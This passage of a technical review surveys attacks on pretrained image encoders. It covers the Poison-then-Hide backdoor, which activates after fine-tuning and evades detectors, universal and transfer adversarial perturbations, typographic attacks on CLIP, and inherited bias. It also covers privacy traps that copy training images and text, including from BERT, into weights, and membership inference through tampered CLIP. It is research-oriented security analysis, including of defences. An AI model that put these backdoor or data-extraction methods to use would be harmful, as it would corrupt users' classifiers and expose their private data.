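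Poison-then-Hide, Jin and colleagues' own attack, drops that assumption. It also allows the user to train every layer, but in exchange the attacker needs some idea of what the user will do. Suppose the attacker expects someone to build a classifier for satellite images and wants it to mistake other scenes for parking lots. They collect some labelled satellite images of their own and proceed in three stages:

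1. They fine-tune several copies of the clean encoder on these images, as stand-ins for future users. They then look for a faint pattern that makes the fine-tuned copies answer "parking lot" but has little effect on the original.
2. They train the encoder on the satellite images. Most have their correct labels, and a small share carry the pattern and the label "parking lot". Other loss terms keep the encoder close to the original.
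3. They train it again until some other class scores higher than "parking lot" on images with the pattern. This hides the backdoor before release.

Jin and colleagues don't claim to know why the user's training undoes the third stage but not the second. Possibly the third stage only has to change which class scores highest. The encoder may still represent the pattern much as it represents parking lots, in which case training it to recognise parking lots would restore the link between the two.

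Their experiments with a ResNet-50 on RESISC partly support this. Encoders that had learned the satellite task better in the second stage tended to have a higher ASR after the user's training, with a correlation of 0.54. But learning the task isn't enough by itself. Hibernated Backdoor's encoder classified 68.12% of the satellite images correctly before release, yet its ASR after fine-tuning was only 12.30%. The trigger also matters, since fine-tuning largely erased the attack when Jin and colleagues replaced the optimised pattern with random noise, a regular wave or the trigger from Latent Backdoor. A pattern optimised against a single simulated user was unreliable, but using more than five simulated users helped little more.

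### What Poison-then-Hide achieved

On RESISC with a ResNet-50, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% at release to 87.05% after full fine-tuning. With CLIP's B/16 encoder, it rose from 6.11% to 60.41%.

The low values at release are weak evidence that the backdoor stays dormant in frozen use. Jin and colleagues measured the 0.01% with a classifier whose accuracy on RESISC was 2.09%, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. Because that classifier couldn't recognise parking lots, its results don't show whether the encoder already gives triggered images similar embeddings to parking lots. The paper includes no test in which the user freezes the released encoder and trains only a head, so the backdoor might stay dormant in that setting, or training a head might be enough to activate it.

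The next table gives results after full fine-tuning for which Jin and colleagues report both measures. They exclude images that really show the target class from the flip rate. UC Merced is another collection of aerial photos that includes parking lots. Camelyon17 contains the microscope images of lymph nodes, and the ones used here come from a hospital that was not in the user's training data. DINOv2 is an image-only encoder.

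| Encoder | Attacker's data | User's data | ASR | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | RESISC | UC Merced | 94.11% | 87.46% |
| CLIP B/16 | RESISC | UC Merced | 61.04% | 48.91% |
| DINOv2 | RESISC | UC Merced | 55.78% | 39.74% |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | Camelyon17 | 91.94% | 71.81% |
| DINOv2 | Camelyon17 | Camelyon17 | 71.54% | 40.47% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | SVHN | 54.10% | 45.22% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | MNIST | 10.37% | 0.04% |

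The flip rates are the better guide, particularly on Camelyon17, where the target is again "no tumour". The CLIP result on UC Merced varies widely between runs. Its 95% confidence interval extends almost 20 points either side of the 61% average ASR, so a given attacker might do much better or worse.

Poison-then-Hide's advantage over its predecessors varies by dataset. On SVHN it reached 54.10%, practically the same as Hibernated Backdoor (53.81%) and FAB (52.33%). Its advantage is large on the satellite images. With CLIP on UC Merced, none of the four rival attacks had a flip rate above 1.34%. But FAB may not have worked as intended in this comparison. It is supposed to be dormant at release, yet its ASR on RESISC was already above 97% before the user's training.

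Jin and colleagues also tested the attack once against LoRA adaptation, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR10 and adapted to SVHN with 2.54% of the parameters trainable. The ASR was 54.98%, about the same as after full fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was 96.21%. One run with a small convolutional network is weak evidence about LoRA on CLIP, but it shows that activating the backdoor doesn't always require changing every weight.

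### When the attacker guesses wrong

The attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and the target class. In the CLIP experiment on UC Merced, the attacker knew that the user would classify aerial scenes and that parking lots would be one of the classes, but didn't have the user's photos. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack would work on an unrelated task.

The attack can fail even when the user's classes match the attacker's. The last two rows of the table start from the same attack, prepared on SVHN's photos of house numbers with the digit 2 as the target. When the user trained on MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwritten form, clean accuracy was 99.39% but the flip rate fell from 45.22% to 0.04%. The remaining ASR of about 10% is the share of images that the classifier labelled "2" without the trigger. Changing only the test images had almost the same effect. Classifiers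 trained on house numbers still classified 89.18% of the handwritten digits correctly, but their flip rate was 1.07%.

RESISC and UC Merced were evidently similar enough for the attack to transfer between them, unlike house numbers and handwriting. An attacker cannot reliably tell in advance whether two datasets are similar enough. Image quality also matters. Strong random noise in the UC Merced images reduced the ResNet-50's ASR from 93.88% to 36.27%, although clean accuracy also fell, from 89.50% to 74.13%.

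The user's data may also include the images that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. On RESISC, the attack success rate was 99.65% when the user had none of these images. It averaged just under 50% with a quarter or half of them, though it varied greatly between runs, and fell to 7.22% with three quarters and zero with all of them. This overlap could protect a user who trains on a popular public dataset that the attacker also used, but not a hospital or company with private images.

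Having much more data than the attacker didn't protect the user. In an experiment on SVHN, the attacker had 3,000 images and the user had about 200 times as many, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 55.29%.

### Tests against seven defences

Jin and colleagues tested Poison-then-Hide against two detectors, one input filter, three repair methods and a tool that both detects and repairs. Unless noted otherwise, the encoder was a ResNet-50 and the task was RESISC.

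Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small pattern that triggers one class, flagged none of the five encoders at release and one of the five fine-tuned classifiers. Even there, the true target was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious. DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that gives many images nearly the same embedding, flagged none of the ten models. Both methods look for compact triggers, but this trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

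DeDe reconstructs each input from its embedding and rejects those whose reconstruction looks wrong. It lowered the attack success rate from 87.05% to 17.68%, but mainly by rejecting most images, including clean ones. Only 21.19% of clean images passed, and the backdoor still worked on 95.56% of the triggered images that passed. With CLIP, 11.08% of clean images passed.

Jin and colleagues tested the repair methods more strictly by training the repaired models again on clean data. Fine-Pruning removes the channels that respond least to clean images. MIMIC trains the suspect model to imitate a reference encoder, which was either clean or pruned. MARTINI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to label images correctly even when they contain it.

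| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after more clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, at release | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-Pruning, after fine-tuning | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, at release | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, at release | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, after fine-tuning | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, after fine-tuning | 2.89% | 25.06% |
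| MARTINI | 99.85% | 81.50% |

The ASR rose again in every case except with MARTINI, which had barely affected the backdoor to begin with. A user who pruned the fine-tuned classifier would have good reason to train it further, since pruning had cut its accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. The extra training restored the accuracy but more than doubled the ASR. MIMIC with a clean reference did best, but a user who has a trusted encoder of the same kind could use that encoder instead.

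The paper doesn't make clear which model MARTINI had to repair. It describes a fine-tuned classifier, but the starting accuracy and attack success rate it reports are those of the encoder before the hiding stage.

CLIP-Inspector was the exception. It reconstructs a trigger using images unrelated to the task, then uses the trigger to repair the model. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the ASR to 2.15%, roughly the rate expected from a trigger with no effect among 45 classes, while clean accuracy stayed at 95.07%. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the tool because it was designed for CLIP models whose users train only the text prompts. They don't report how often it flags clean models or whether the backdoor returns after more training. The tool works only on CLIP.

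## Attacks and flaws that need no tampering with the encoder

A user who downloads a clean encoder from its official source can still be attacked, because the attacker can download the same file. Every encoder represents some inputs incorrectly, even without a backdoor, and an attacker can use the public weights to search for those inputs. Some flaws cause errors without an attacker because the encoder learned them from its training data.

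### Moving an embedding without knowing the classifier

The outsider wants a small change $d$ to an image $x$ that makes the user's classifier answer wrongly, but doesn't know the user's head, classes or training images. So they attack the part they do have, the encoder $f$, and look for

$$\max_{d}\ \|f(x+d) - f(x)\| \quad \text{with no colour value changing by more than } \varepsilon$$

Image files usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 10/255 lets each value change by at most 10.

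Under frozen use, the attacker has every layer of the finished classifier except the last. With a linear head, the change moves the gap between class $t$ and a rival $k$ by

$$(w_t - w_k)\cdot\big(f(x+d) - f(x)\big)$$

The attacker can compute the second factor exactly and make it large, but doesn't know whether it points in a direction the head uses. In the made-up embeddings from the section on poisoned data, a clean dog is (1, 0, 0), a clean bus is (0, 1, 0) and the head ignores the third number. Moving the dog to (0.6, 0, 0.8) changes its embedding by a distance of 0.89, but "dog" still scores 0.6 higher than "bus". Moving it the same distance to (0.6, 0.8, 0) makes the head answer "bus".

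Zero-shot use also exposes the last layer to attackers, because the text encoder is public too and the class names are usually easy to guess. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the B/16 version of CLIP this way on 16 datasets. Pixel changes of at most 1/255 cut its average accuracy from 63.6% to 1.0%.

Full fine-tuning turns $f$ into a different encoder $f'$. If $r(x) = f'(x) - f(x)$ is what the user's training added, then

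$$f'(x+d) - f'(x) = \big[f(x+d) - f(x)\big] + \big[r(x+d) - r(x)\big]$$

The attacker controls the first bracket but can't see the second. The altered image never appears in the user's data, so nothing in clean training specifically pushes the second bracket to cancel the first. But even partial cancellation can make the attack fail. In the example, the first bracket is (−0.4, 0.8, 0). If the second is (0.1, −0.2, 0) and the clean dog stays where it was, the altered dog ends up at (0.7, 0.6, 0), and "dog" still scores slightly higher than the attacker's label.

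### One perturbation or patch for every image

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, an attack that produces a single faint perturbation or small visible patch that works on any input. The attacker needs the encoder and a collection of unrelated images, but doesn't need to know the pretraining data or the user's task.

A small network generates the perturbation, and the attacker trains it with three loss terms. The main one, for an image $x_i$ and its altered version $x_i'$, is

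$$L_{adv} = \log\frac{e^{s(x_i',\,x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{s(x_i',\,x_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. This is roughly the contrastive loss turned upside down. It falls as the altered image becomes less similar to its own original and more similar to other images. A second term rewards changes to edges and fine texture, on which image networks rely heavily, and a third keeps the overall change small.

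Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 encoders pretrained with 14 different methods on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet. The user trained a linear layer on top of each encoder. The perturbation limit was 10/255, and the patch covered 3% of the image. The table gives the results for the encoder pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a contrastive method, when the attacker had only CIFAR10 images.

| User's task | Clean accuracy | Success, perturbation | Success, patch |
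|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 69.51% | 71.94% | 90.30% |
| STL10 | 62.49% | 55.87% | 89.42% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.71% | 64.30% | 94.33% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 48.79% | 71.52% | 99.02% |

Success means something different here than for backdoors because there is no target class. Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's goal as changing the classifier's prediction. Some of the weaker attacks in their comparison score below 10% on STL10, where clean classifiers already get more than a third of the images wrong. The rates in the table therefore can't be plain error rates, and they probably leave out most of the errors the classifier would have made anyway.

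Depending on the encoder, the perturbation succeeded 61.02% to 88.35% of the time and the patch 77.67% to 94.67%, averaged over the four tasks and two choices of attacker's data. Many of the patch results are close to the rates expected if the classifier gave every patched image the same answer, which are 90% with ten equally common classes and 99% with 100. The paper's plots are consistent with this, showing the altered images clustered together, away from all the clean ones.

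These encoders are small and took images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Zhou and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on traffic signs with five versions of CLIP, from ResNet-50 to L/14. The perturbations often also worked against encoders pretrained with other methods or on other data, so the attacker may not need to know exactly which encoder the user has.

Four defences had little effect on the attack. Adding random noise to the input lowered the classifier's accuracy but hardly affected the patch. Pruning between 10% and 70% of the weights didn't stop the attack, and neither did fully fine-tuning an encoder pretrained with MoCo v2+, another contrastive method. Adversarial training of the encoder, meaning training on images altered to cause errors, made the perturbation slightly less effective until the attacker strengthened it. It had no effect on the patch, perhaps because it trained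 the encoder against faint changes across the whole image rather than a large change in one corner.

### Perturbations made to outlast fine-tuning

An attacker who expects the user to fine-tune can aim at the layers that will change least. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared encoders before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers, which detect edges and textures common to all images, had moved much less than the late ones. Their attack, L4A, searches for a single perturbation that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

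$$\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f^{1}(x+d)\|^2$$

Here $f^1$ is the output of the first layer. The excess activity then floods the later layers and masks the features they need, such as the wheels and lamps of a car. In the decomposition above, $r$ is small at the depth where the attack works.

The next table compares L4A with UAP, an older universal attack that pushes images across the decision boundaries of a complete classifier. UAP needs class predictions, so Ban and Dong fitted a linear head to each pretrained encoder. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.05, slightly more than AdvEncoder's 10/255 (about 0.039). The ResNets were pretrained contrastively without captions, and the ViT-B/16 was pretrained to fill in missing parts of images.

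| Encoder | Attack | Pretrained encoder, ImageNet | After fine-tuning, average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UAP | 95.34% | 55.16% |
| ResNet-50 | L4A | 45.54% | 71.16% |
| ResNet-101 | UAP | 88.14% | 43.86% |
| ResNet-101 | L4A | 37.44% | 66.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | UAP | 98.46% | 55.16% |
| ViT-B/16 | L4A | 94.15% | 94.00% |

The success rates here are error rates, so they include ordinary mistakes. The two columns also cover different tasks, and Ban and Dong ran each experiment only once. Even so, the reversal is large. The attack that suits the pretrained classifier loses about 40 points when the user fine-tunes on another task, while the one aimed at the first layer loses nothing. Training L4A on random noise as well, to make it depend less on ImageNet's colours and contrast, raised the ResNet-50 average to 77.80%.

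More fine-tuning didn't protect the user against altered images either. After five passes through the data, one model had 95.38% accuracy on clean STL10 images and 55.02% on altered ones. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on clean images but fallen to 28.96% on altered ones.

A fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 misclassified 93.61% of images under the best version of L4A. This rate reflects the classifiers as much as the attack, because a much simpler older method reached 89.06%. On one of the datasets, eight of the eleven attacks gave exactly the same error rate, 80.41%. Ban and Dong's results list this dataset as CIFAR100, but 80.41% is the error rate of a classifier that predicts "one" for every image in SVHN, the house-number dataset. The column labels are probably mixed up, and the fine-tuned CLIP was most likely giving the same answer for every image.

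### How much full fine-tuning protects

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison between a fixed encoder and a fully fine-tuned one. The study used ten tasks and three ViT-B encoders with different kinds of pretraining, and adapted each encoder in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the existing layers. LoRA and AdaptFormer keep the downloaded weights fixed.

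The paper's own attack makes a separate perturbation for each image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector at every layer. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the clean and altered images' vectors, starting at the first layer. If the similarity doesn't fall far enough there, the attack finds the later layers that are easiest to disturb and targets them together. The most vulnerable layers depended on the pretraining. They were the early layers in the encoder trained to reconstruct missing patches, the middle layers in DINO (trained without labels) and layers near the end in AugReg (trained with labels).

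All attacks had a perturbation limit of 10/255, and any wrong answer again counts as a success. PAP is Ban and Dong's universal attack. NRDM is an earlier attack that disturbs internal features separately for each image.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50.72% | 63.22% | 66.50% |
| NRDM | 82.49% | 85.81% | 92.53% |
| Zheng and colleagues' attack | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

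Full fine-tuning reduces the success of all three attacks, but it helps less against stronger ones. Against the strongest, the whole advantage comes from the DINO encoder. It is largest on house numbers, where the error rate was 37.09% with full fine-tuning, 78.00% with LoRA and 90.28% with AdaptFormer. Reading digits is far from what DINO learned on ImageNet, so the user's training probably had to change the encoder more. Zheng and colleagues did not test a frozen encoder with only a trained head. Because a frozen encoder does not change at all, the perturbations should carry over at least as well as they do with LoRA.

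The attack also worked on tasks other than classification. On a fully trained system that labels every pixel of a scene, it lowered the standard measure of overlap with the correct labels from 48.13 to 15.54.

### Robust CLIP encoders

The provider, or anyone willing to republish an improved version, can make the encoder itself harder to disturb. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains CLIP's image encoder to match altered images with the captions of their true classes. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It trains a new encoder $f_R$ to keep even the worst altered image near the place where the original encoder put the clean one:

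$$L(x) = \max_{d}\ \|f_R(x+d) - f(x)\|^2$$

Because $d$ can be zero, the loss also keeps clean embeddings near their old positions, so a head trained on the original CLIP should still work.

Frozen use passes this robustness on for the same reason it passes on a backdoor. A linear head's scores can change only a little when the embedding barely moves. Training doesn't guarantee that every altered image's embedding will stay close, because it includes only the changes its own search finds. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of training needs a lot of data and often lowers clean accuracy, and that several methods after TeCoA, including FARE, try to reduce forgetting in the encoder.

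It is less certain whether the robustness survives full fine-tuning. Ban and Dong trained a ResNet-50 for robustness, without using labels, and then fine-tuned it on the ten tasks, either normally or with adversarial training. The table gives the average error rates under the noise-trained version of L4A.

| Pretraining | Normal fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.80% | 30.04% |
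| Adversarial | 68.91% | 31.60% |

Robust pretraining helped by about nine points if the user then fine-tuned normally, but made no difference if the user did adversarial training. The errors in the right-hand column barely depend on which attack Ban and Dong used, so many of them are probably ordinary mistakes by less accurate classifiers.

Zheng and colleagues got a much better result with XCiT, a transformer that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Error rates stayed well below 30% after normal full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA, even though clean accuracy was similar. Part of the difference may come from the encoder or the training method. The limit was also 10/255, lower than the 0.05 used before.

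LoRA's worse result here is surprising because it leaves the robust weights in place. One explanation is that keeping the encoder fixed also keeps the attacker's copy accurate. Both papers computed their perturbations on the pretrained encoder, so a low error rate can mean either that the fine-tuned classifier is robust or only that it no longer matches the attacker's copy. An attacker who can query the finished system, or who starts from a less robust encoder, might do better against XCiT than these figures suggest. A user who needs robustness after full fine-tuning shouldn't rely on the encoder's pretraining to provide it.

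### Defences for the user and what they cost

Adversarial training on the user's own task is the most direct defence, but it has to cover the right attacks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on CIFAR10 with images altered by one of two attacks, then tested them against both.

| Encoder | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Zheng's attack | Accuracy under PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
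| AugReg | PAP | 97.69% | 26.25% | 97.89% |
| AugReg | Zheng's attack | 90.5% | 87.75% | 90.52% |
| DINO | PAP | 98.28% | 24.35% | 98.36% |
| DINO | Zheng's attack | 89.08% | 88.13% | 89.72% |

Training against one universal perturbation protects the classifier from that perturbation with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but leaves it vulnerable to perturbations made separately for each image. Protecting against both lowers clean accuracy by seven to nine points.

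*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) argues that older defences fail here because the user's data differ from the pretraining data and because pretrained weights are easily damaged. It proposes its own method, Gen-AF. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, and that the user has to repeat it for every task.

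Lei and colleagues' alternative, ZePAD, appeared in February 2026 and uses three encoders instead of one. Two are public encoders with different pretraining, which the user adversarially trains once. One loss term trains them to classify altered images correctly, and another keeps the distances between altered images similar to those between the clean originals. The third encoder trains only on the user's clean data. Each encoder has its own head, and the system weights their predictions by confidence. The clean encoder tends to be more confident about ordinary images and the other two about altered ones, so a difference in confidence can also reveal an attack.

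Lei and colleagues report that their defence, ZePAD, raises accuracy under attack by up to 73 points. Clean accuracy, averaged over 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, was almost unchanged on CIFAR10 and STL10, but rose from 79.18% to 94.51% on traffic signs and from 66.41% to 94.59% on house numbers. Most of these gains in clean accuracy probably have little to do with the defence, because the baseline seems to be a frozen encoder with a trained head, whereas ZePAD includes a whole network trained on the user's task. The "zero-sacrifice" claim is true only on average, as one encoder lost 3.83 points on CIFAR10. The user also has to run three encoders on every image and needs enough data to train one of them from scratch.

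Using two public encoders may not stop a single perturbation from fooling both. The perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks* also work on CLIP models outside the set used to build them, although those models had no adversarial training.

Test-time defences leave the user's training alone and correct each image as it arrives. The one in *Backdoor as Probe*, published in September 2026, turns a backdoor to the defender's use. Wang and colleagues measured the average shift that attacks cause in one internal layer of CLIP and derived from it a direction $t$ along which clean images hardly vary. They then edited that layer's weights:

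$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}$$

An activation $h$ now produces the extra output $\frac{t\cdot h}{\|t\|^2}\,y$, where $y$ is a direction the defender has chosen. This output is zero when $h$ has no component along $t$, and equals $y$ when $h = t$. If the response along $y$ is large, the system treats the image as an attack and adds a small perturbation of its own, which moves the embedding first away from its current position and then towards the region where clean images lie.

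The table gives averages over the 16 datasets for zero-shot CLIP B/16, under attacks with a limit of 1/255. The times are averaged over clean and attacked images on one consumer graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms |
| Backdoor as Probe | 61.1% | 52.3% | 30.6 ms |
| R-TPT (adjusts the prompt to each image) | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176.3 ms |
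| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 5.4 ms |

The new method is about as effective as R-TPT and much faster, mainly because it takes only 3.75 milliseconds to process a clean image. Its protection weakens against stronger attacks. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy was 35.3% on general objects but only 8.2% on scenes, where R-TPT kept 26.4%. On ImageNet, an attacker who also tried to avoid triggering the probe reduced accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. That attacker didn't optimise against the correction step, so accuracy may be lower against one who did.

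All of these tests used zero-shot CLIP, not a trained head. The defence helped the vision-language model LLaVA only slightly. Under one attack on its captions, with perturbations limited to 16/255, the defence raised the captioning score from 21.1 to 24.6, compared with 100 for unaltered images.

### Reading the label instead of the object

An attacker who guesses the class names can fool CLIP with handwritten text, without any optimisation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and zero-shot CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

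CLIP's training makes this mistake likely. Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, on packaging, signs and book covers, so reading them helps CLIP match an image with its caption. Nothing in the loss separates a picture of an iPod from a picture of the word "iPod". Radford and colleagues counted reading among the skills CLIP had learned from captions, and it is useful to people searching a collection of screenshots.

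A trained head may be less exposed than the zero-shot classifier because it doesn't compare images with the embeddings of words. How much less depends on the user's training images. If none of them contains writing, the head has learned nothing about the features that writing changes, so a note may have little effect or an unpredictable one. If they show products in their packaging, the brand name predicts the class, and the head will learn to rely on it. A competitor's label on the product could then mislead the head.

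Full fine-tuning could teach the encoder to ignore writing, but only if relying on it raises the training loss. On photos of correctly labelled products, reading the text lowers the loss, so fine-tuning may even strengthen the encoder's reliance on it. Adding photos that contain deliberately misleading notes, annotated with the correct class, would penalise that reliance. With a frozen encoder, the same photos can only teach the head to put less weight on features that respond to text, and the head may need those same features to recognise the object.

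### Biases that come with the encoder

An encoder also carries associations that nobody intended. OpenAI's model card for CLIP describes a test in which the model sorted photos of faces into categories, including crime-related and non-human ones. The results showed significant disparities by race and gender, which changed depending on how the testers defined the classes. Users of a zero-shot classifier therefore influence its bias just by choosing the class names.

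Such biases in a pretrained model can persist even when the user deliberately balances their own dataset to exclude them. *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman et al., 2022) found this with both fixed features and full fine-tuning. Its models were pretrained on ImageNet and other standard datasets, so the size of the effect could be different in CLIP.

An encoder's bias can affect a head even when the head is trained on balanced data. Suppose an encoder has learned to represent "kitchen" and "woman" partly by the same feature, and a user trains a head to recognise kitchens. The user's photos show equally many men and women in every type of room. The shared feature still helps identify kitchens, so the head gives it a positive weight, and photos of women in offices get a slightly higher kitchen score than photos of men in offices. Balancing the data lowers that weight, because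 training then penalises the higher kitchen scores that the feature gives to women in offices, but the weight falls to zero only if other features identify kitchens equally well.

Full fine-tuning can split the shared feature into two, which is impossible when the encoder is frozen, but only as far as the split reduces the loss on the user's images. If the classifier already gets nearly all of those images right, the remaining loss does little to separate the two, and the association can reappear on harder images. Clean accuracy won't reveal the association, so the user has to compare error rates between groups on images that vary the suspected feature while the correct answer stays the same.

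## How a tampered encoder can expose the user's training data

An attacker may tamper with an encoder to steal the user's private training images rather than to cause wrong answers. In the most powerful attack of this kind, the attacker prepares the weights so that full fine-tuning copies individual images into them. Full fine-tuning erases many ordinary backdoors, but this attack depends on it. Freezing the encoder prevents the copying, although the trained head can still leak information about the images.

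### How a weight update can store an image

A typical unit in a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$, adds a bias $b$ and passes on the result if it is positive:

$$h = \max(0,\ w\cdot x + b)$$

When the result is negative, the unit outputs zero and training on $x$ leaves its weights alone. When it is positive, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\nabla_w L = g\,x, \qquad \nabla_b L = g, \qquad \text{where } g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

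A training step on an input $x$ changes a unit's weights $w$ by a multiple of $x$ and changes its bias $b$ by the multiplier itself. Suppose $x$ is (0.2, 0.7) and the multiplier is 0.3. The step lowers $w$ by (0.06, 0.21) and $b$ by 0.3, and dividing the first change by the second recovers $x$. The attacker chose the starting weights, so they can work out both changes from the finished model. If $x$ is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a single unit can store all 3,072 of its numbers.

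Ordinary training blurs this record because many images change the same unit. Suppose a second example, (0.6, 0.3), is in the same batch and changes the unit with the same multiplier, 0.3. The total change is then (0.24, 0.30) to the weights and 0.6 to the bias. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.4, 0.5), the average of the two examples. Later batches would mix in many more examples.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) introduces the data trap, a unit that stores one image and then switches itself off. The division trick comes from attacks on federated learning, where many people train a shared model and a malicious server can see each update. But the provider of an encoder sees only the finished model, so the stored image has to remain intact through thousands of further updates.

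The attacker sets the trap to react to very few images, so that two of them seldom fall in the same batch. Once the trap has stored an image $\hat{x}$, its value for any other image $x$ is

$$(w\cdot x + b) - \eta g\,(\hat{x}\cdot x + 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Pixel values between 0 and 1 make the last bracket at least 1. If $g$ is positive and large enough, the value is then negative for every image, and the trap stays off for the rest of the training.

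In the two-number example, suppose the trap starts with $w$ = (−0.5, 1) and $b$ = −0.55. Its value for (0.2, 0.7) is 0.05, so it activates. The update changes $w$ to (−0.56, 0.79) and $b$ to −0.85. No input with values between 0 and 1 can now produce more than 0.79 − 0.85 = −0.06, so the trap has closed.

Whether $g$ is positive depends partly on chance. The attacker amplifies the trap's output until it overwhelms the normal signal, so the model assigns the image to a practically random class. If that class is wrong, training pushes the trap's output down and closes it. If the class is right, training opens the trap further and many images activate it. With $C$ classes, the class is right for about one trap in $C$.

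### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr first tested a small network with 64 traps, trained on 10,000 CIFAR10 images. With ten classes, about 58 of the 64 traps should close properly. Most recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals, and some of the failures were mixtures of two images.

Feng and Tramèr then attacked a ViT-B/32, an image encoder with about the same design as CLIP's B/32 version but without CLIP's pretraining. It splits each image into 49 patches, so simple traps would collect single patches from different images. They therefore grouped the traps so that all the patches of one image activate together. After the encoder was fully fine-tuned on Caltech 101, a set of photos of objects in 101 classes, they recovered recognisable greyscale pictures at a resolution of about 56 by 56 pixels.

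The same approach worked on BERT, a text encoder, which Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned to sort 5,452 questions by type. In one run, 13 of the 16 recovered texts contained a complete training question, some followed by stray words. Across all their experiments, they recovered dozens of examples, a tiny share of the data. But an attacker can design a trap to favour images that resemble a chosen picture. Recovering separate patches instead of whole images could also reveal parts of thousands of images, and one patch may be enough to show a face.

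The attack lowered the ViT's accuracy on Caltech 101 from 95.0% with the original encoder to 82.6%. Removing some of the encoder's layers and features to make room for the traps lowered accuracy to 91.3% by itself. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting from a larger encoder. They report only runs in which training didn't break down, arguing that a user would retry after a failure. They also used the user's own data, though only loosely, to set how easily the traps activate. This was meant to imitate an attacker with similar images.

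The choice of optimiser could matter even more. All of these runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam, which is popular for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so if a unit activated once, all its weights would change by nearly the same amount. The attacker could no longer recover the image from the ratio. The traps would probably need a different design to work with Adam, and it is also unclear how well they would work in CLIP or under LoRA.

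The attacker needs the finished model's weights to read the traps in the ViT or BERT, and could get them if, for example, the user publishes them. With query access alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR10 image from the small network in under 10,000 queries, but they had to send it arbitrary numbers, which a system that accepts only ordinary image files wouldn't allow.

### Finding out whether an image was in the training set

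Membership inference means finding out whether the user trained on a particular image. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a classifier only on photos of patients with one disease, knowing that someone's photo was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, tampered with CLIP to make this easier. Their attacker already has the images in question, with their labels, and can see the finished classifier's scores but not its weights. Write $T$ for these target images and $A$ for a set of other images from the same source. Before release, the attacker trains CLIP to minimise

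$$\alpha\,L(A) - (1-\alpha)\,L(T)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on each set and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The first term keeps the encoder useful, while the second makes it unusually bad at classifying the targets. If the user then trains on a target, its loss falls sharply. If not, it tends to stay high. The attacker can judge the difference by training 16 similar models on known data.

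The experiments used CLIP's B/32 encoder with 1,000 targets. The user trained on a random half of each dataset, with a head initialized from the text embeddings of the class names. The table gives the share of targets in the training set that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the targets outside it.

| Dataset and training | Identified, clean encoder | Identified, tampered encoder | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, tampered encoder |
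|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, full fine-tuning | 2.6% | 13.1% | 96.16% | 95.67% |
| CIFAR100, full fine-tuning | 5.9% | 16.4% | 84.37% | 83.43% |
| ImageNet, full fine-tuning | 18.8% | 50.3% | 74.95% | 74.79% |
| ImageNet, frozen use with a linear head | 2.4% | 32.4% | 71.08% | 68.15% |

If 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet targets were in the training set, an attacker with a tampered encoder would identify about 250 of them after full fine-tuning and wrongly label five other targets as training data. With a clean encoder, the attacker would identify about 94 of the 500.

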